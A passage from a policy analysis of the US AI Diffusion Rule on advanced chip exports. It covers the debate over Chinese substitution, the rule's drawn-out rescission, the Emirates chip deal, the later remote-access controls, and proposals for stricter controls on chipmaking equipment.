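Allen described the rule as a "diplomatic carrot", because governments and companies could get more chips by accepting its conditions. His model was the Emirates, where G42 had agreed to cut ties with Chinese technology in return for a partnership with Microsoft and access to American chips. Emirati diplomats had told him they were willing to break with China on AI because American technology was so much better.

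The Microsoft deal is only one case, and it was slow. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, American officials spent months helping to broker it and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Published terms might have made later deals faster, and Heim and Egan both counted this in the rule's favour.

The bargain also works only if the buyer has no other supplier. John Villasenor of Brookings argued that it would soon have one, because caps would create a shortage and countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the Emirates would respond by investing in supply chains beyond the reach of American law and forming closer technology ties with China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at first said only that the company could comply, but Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) took a view similar to Villasenor's. Smith compared the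 danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telephone networks.

The defenders replied that China had hardly any chips to sell. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, could process about 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month at the level Huawei's AI chips need. Chips for phones and laptops competed for the same production line. Allen concluded that the alternative to American chips was "no AI chips". SemiAnalysis projected 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI chips, most of them much more powerful, in American companies' data centres in the United States. Goodrich said nobody had found a large data centre outside China running on Chinese chips. Two of the roughly 260 AI models with known hardware in Epoch AI's database had used Huawei hardware.

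This was good evidence about January 2025, but it went out of date quickly. In April, Allen told Congress that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, two and a half times his January figure. SMIC had bought equipment from two other Chinese companies, which had acquired it legally and never fully used it. If SMIC gave all of that capacity to Huawei's AI chips, it could make millions of them a year. Allen did not expect it to do so, and Chinese buyers would have come first. Still, the forecast makes his earlier "no AI chips" claim look too confident.

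The absence of Chinese data centres abroad is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most countries had been free to buy Nvidia's chips until then and had no reason to choose Huawei's. Heim warned that the most likely way for the rule to fail was for officials to assume that because China could not fill the gap now, it never would. He wanted the evidence reviewed every six months or every year.

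Estevez denied that American controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, saying those efforts had "nothing to do with export controls". That goes too far, since Harithas, like Ball, linked the push to earlier American measures against Huawei and ZTE. Egan made the more defensible claim that China was already trying so hard that one more rule would change little. She also doubted that other countries would pay for independence. Western governments had complained for eight or nine years about relying on China for critical minerals but had done little to diversify.

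Harithas agreed that China could not replace Nvidia in the short term. He worried that tier 2 countries would accept the rule in public while gradually working together on cheaper, less powerful chips for everyday uses, though he admitted that designs for these were at an early stage. The rule might also have pushed those countries towards open models, which it exempted and which Chinese developers were giving away. He admitted that few tier 2 countries had the computing power to train a leading open model themselves, but they could still build on a Chinese one. Harithas put no date or probability on any of this.

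He and several of the rule's supporters proposed giving countries a way to move up a tier. Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong data centre security and technology controls change tiers or obtain more chips. It proposed stricter terms for countries at high risk of smuggling. Before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies, they would have had to match American export controls, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The Carnegie Endowment article proposed immediately adding Israel, Switzerland and all of the European Union to the top group. These changes would have strengthened the incentive to cooperate, since a government has little reason to make a difficult break with China if it will stay in tier 2 whatever it does.

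Much of the disagreement about backfill depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. The defenders' figures on Chinese chips covered a year or two, while Villasenor was asking how the rule would look in a decade. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner as early as late 2026 or 2027, and on that schedule a two-year lead could justify causing a great deal of resentment. Harithas accepted that the tradeoff might be worthwhile if the time was that short. On a longer schedule, the United States would have given up its customers' goodwill to protect a lead that, judging by the SemiAnalysis figures, it was not about to lose.

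## Diplomatic cost, repeal and the record since May 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before it could produce any evidence of its effects. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) says that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and undermined relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", but gives no figures for any of these claims. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement later.

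BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One advised companies on preventing diversion. Another warned of the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train and run models on American chips. The third covered Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, under General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods they know are connected to an export violation. A foreign company that turned to Huawei to escape American limits was therefore taking a legal risk even without the Diffusion Rule.

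### Eighteen months to remove a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to rule on the status of Commerce's announcement that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect despite the press release. One version of the release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO also concluded that Commerce's blanket refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

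By then the promised replacement had already failed once. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory review office a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the strategy document that Ball had helped to write. According to the official agenda entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the rule would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place. Press reports described a draft with stricter tiers of review for larger orders. Commerce withdrew the rule on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

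The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the exception for manufacturers moving chips through their supply chains and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

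The long interval caused at least one practical problem. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to another part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. BIS did not answer publicly until 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement still applied.

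NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the interval as a year in which the administration had "left the door open", and added that nobody knew how many chips had gone through. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap. Whoever is right about the law, the confusion came from how the administration dropped the rule, since a prompt formal rescission could have restored the 2023 wording. The episode also illustrates Ball's point about complexity better than most of his own examples, because the two rules had become so entangled that officials could not ignore one without casting doubt on the other.

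### Ball's part in the decision

Ball was working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy when BIS made its announcement, but nothing in the public record shows that he had a part in the decision. He served for four months and had left by August, so he was new to the job in mid-May. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that the office had no formal power and that AI business passed to him by default only after the National Security Council was reorganised in late May. He also described the administration's general attitude to agency rules as "That's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it."

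His views before he joined don't suggest that he pressed for outright repeal either. In January he had called the rule better than what it replaced. He approved of the repeal afterwards, and he says "we" when discussing the administration's policy, but that is normal for someone who had just left it.

### "A huge slap in the face"

Ball gave his fullest account of the diplomatic damage in August 2025, in an interview with Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He said the Diffusion Rule was always foreign governments' first concern when they came to talk about computing power, and that they had felt it was "a huge slap in the face". He called it an "unnecessary self own" to put India and Brazil, two of the largest democracies and growth markets for AI, in a tier that meant the United States liked them but did not trust them.

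Ball's account is first-hand, which none of the think-tank critics could offer, but it has the usual weaknesses of such testimony. He named no official and quoted no conversation. The governments he met were dealing with a new administration that had signalled it wanted to repeal the rule, so they had good reason to complain loudly. Ball also raised the subject partly to answer people who said the Trump administration was harming America's reputation.

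The public record supports Ball's claim that the rule drew complaints from abroad. On the day BIS announced it, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned, and that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A May 2025 Carnegie Endowment article by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy reported that India and Israel had complained about being excluded from the top group. eNCA's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* presented the repeal as a response to countries that said they were being shut out.

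Ball gave good evidence of how governments felt about the rule but little evidence of what they did in response. He did not point to a country that had cancelled an order, refused cooperation or signed with Huawei because of it. A government can resent a rule and still buy Nvidia chips, so the amount of harm the rule did is much harder to establish than the resentment.

His two criticisms of the rule fit together. In January he had thought the rule would change little because few countries wanted hundreds of thousands of chips. If so, the United States offended about 150 countries to enforce limits that most of them would never have reached. That argument is weaker for India, which was expected to reach its cap quickly, according to the Carnegie article. The rule would have restrained computing power more there, and India's grievance was about more than status.

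In response to the same complaints, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy instead wanted to keep the tiers and correct them. Besides enlarging the top group, they proposed raising India's cap and ending the 7% limit on cloud companies in any one tier 2 country, which they thought the 25% limit and the security conditions made redundant. They also wanted the United States to tell other governments openly that they could negotiate a move to the top group.

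These changes would have addressed the objections of Israel, Poland and Switzerland fairly well. They would have done less to address the insult Ball described, since India would have stayed in the middle group with a larger allowance, and the proposal offered nothing specific to Brazil. Still, a country that knows how to leave a group has less reason to see its placement there as a judgment on it.

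In the interview, Labenz asked why the United States should hurry to sell chips to the Gulf when China had hardly any to offer. Ball replied that many critics he knew, and many people in the Biden administration, had been "weirdly complacent" about Chinese chipmaking. He thought they were so impressed by extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, that they assumed China would never manage without it. He thought China might find other methods, build at enormous scale or accept tiny profit margins.

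He admitted that he had no deep technical answer, only the observation that China usually catches up a little faster than American analysts expect. That is a sensible assumption for planning, but it is too broad as a criticism of the rule's defenders, because Lennart Heim had warned in January 2025 against underestimating how fast China would catch up. The criticism better fits Gregory Allen's early claim that the alternative to American chips was "no AI chips".

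### The Emirates deal against the old caps

The clearest contrast with the Diffusion Rule is the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, announced the same week as the repeal. Ball said he had worked closely on the negotiations. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version allowed the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

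If those chips were B200s, which are rated at 36,000 TPP each, a year's imports would come to 18 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule's country cap was 790 million TPP over three years. G42's share alone would be 3.6 billion TPP a year, more than four times the three-year cap.

Approved companies could build outside the country cap, though, so it is the wrong comparison for most of these chips. As a national validated end user, G42 could have had up to 5.064 billion TPP in the Emirates by 2027. Three years of deliveries at the reported rate would have given it 10.8 billion, about twice as much. The American companies would have been subject to the 7% limit, so to place 400,000 chips a year in the Emirates, they would together have needed to add about 5.7 million a year worldwide.

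Washington first approved a much smaller sale than the reported deal, which went well beyond the Diffusion Rule's limits. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. At the B200's score, that is about 1.3 billion TPP, which is more than the old country cap but less than the 4.27 billion that the rule would have allowed an approved company by the end of 2026.

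Ball defended the deal as good for both sides. He said the Emirati government took the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously than any other government, and that the United States did not want it building on Chinese technology. The deal also required the Emirates to invest in the United States on a similar scale to the data centres built in Abu Dhabi. This loosely resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American cloud companies keep at least half their computing power at home, but Ball said the Emirati investment could go into energy infrastructure and other things, not just data centres.

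Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that country-by-country bargaining would overwhelm officials or produce lopsided agreements. Three months after the deal was announced, Ball said that his former colleagues at Commerce were still working out the security details, and G42's licence came three months after that. The negotiation was not much faster than the Biden administration's dealings with the same country, but one slow negotiation doesn't show that officials were overwhelmed.

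In July 2025 Trump also ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models and applications that the government will help them sell abroad. Ball said the principle was to treat all countries equally unless they were strategic adversaries. The programme promotes exports and does not replace the licensing rules, so it is better evidence of the administration's aims than of the effect of repeal.

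### Selling to China, then closing the rental market

The next large change, in January 2026, concerned China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. Officials would now judge each application on its merits, subject to conditions. One condition, according to the bureau, limits shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, ten times what the Diffusion Rule's country cap would have allowed India over three years.

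This policy does not follow from repealing the Diffusion Rule, which had left the existing restrictions on China in place. But it makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because a Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to smuggle one or to buy from Huawei.

By contrast, the regulation that formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 added a licence requirement. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let any tier 2 company buy in a year without a licence. Data centres linked together to share work count as one. Existing suppliers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

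Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt because BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. The exception could matter a great deal for a company such as ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems. Officials will have to find out what rented chips are being used for.

The rental problem predated the repeal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes "for years". The Trump administration eventually restricted remote access more than the Biden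 administration had.

The new regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if exporters report the transactions. Oracle could therefore build in Malaysia without a 7% limit, provided it did not rent too much to Chinese customers.

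The change has left Brazil worse off. Ball had cited its place in tier 2 as a needless insult, yet a small Brazilian company that could have relied on the yearly allowance now appears to need a licence for any advanced chip. India is not on the list. The administration has dropped the general ranking of countries but still names some as less trustworthy than others, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could be added.

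Brazil's inclusion only weakly supports the Carnegie prediction that controls on Southeast Asia might push smuggling towards Latin America, because BIS added Brazil and the Southeast Asian countries at the same time.

This regulation also did not follow the hands-off pattern Ball had described. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the regulation the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

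### Smuggling and Huawei since the repeal

The evidence since May 2025 is a poor test of the earlier predictions about diversion and backfill.

The largest recent figure for diversion is the more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China reported by The Information. The same outlet's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the new regulation could help the department answer its critics. If spent entirely on chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each, $7 billion would have bought 175,000 to 280,000 of them, at least as many as Epoch AI's central estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled in all of 2024. But the total does not show how many chips arrived after the repeal.

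Huawei has not obviously become the supplier that critics feared. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that it had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

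This fits the defenders' view that China had few chips to spare. It is weaker evidence about backfill, because it directly concerns a data centre in China, not sales to Malaysia or Brazil. The critics' prediction also depended on the caps. Once Washington dropped them, foreign customers could keep buying from Nvidia, so both sides would expect Huawei's absence abroad.

The rule never applied, so nobody can compare the period since May 2025 with one in which it did. Smuggling was growing before the repeal, and demand for chips rose everywhere. The administration also restricted the H20 and then relented, allowed H200 sales to China, made separate terms with the Emirates and warned companies against using Huawei's chips. Any of these could have changed the same figures. A better test would need records of shipments to each tier 2 country by buyer, before and after the repeal, and an estimate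 of how many of those chips went on to China. Even that would measure only the effect of dropping a rule that companies had just begun to prepare for.

### Controls on the machines that make chips

In testimony to Congress on 20 November 2025, three months after criticising the Diffusion Rule on the podcast, Ball asked for stricter export controls on chipmaking equipment. He set aside the debate over AI chips and argued that the United States had failed to deny China the equipment for making them, which might matter more.

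He began by crediting Trump with the 2019 decision to persuade the Dutch government to block sales of extreme ultraviolet machines, and called it wise. China had since made progress with the previous generation, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, almost all of which come from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands restricts many of these but allows some sales for making older kinds of chip. Ball said that Chinese companies then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines, and that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on them.

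The gaps extend to other equipment. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research mostly cannot sell their tools to Chinese chipmakers, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell equivalent tools. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds", because American companies lose the sales and China gets the technology anyway. Suppliers can also sell China many of the parts inside these machines, including some for extreme ultraviolet systems, which helps Chinese companies build their own.

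Ball told Congress that China meant to catch up within several years and then use subsidised chips to drive American companies out of business. This testimony fits his warning about complacency. If China may catch up sooner than expected, there is a case both for winning foreign customers now and for slowing the Chinese factories that would compete for them.

Ball's proposal fits less comfortably with his complaint about diplomacy. He wanted the United States to try persuasion first and, if that failed in the near term, to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called a broad use of that power diplomatically and strategically risky, and the main targets would be companies in the Netherlands and Japan, both tier 1 allies. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which had set terms for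 buyers almost everywhere, Ball's proposal would put pressure on a few suppliers in a few countries, but it would still mean overruling friendly governments.
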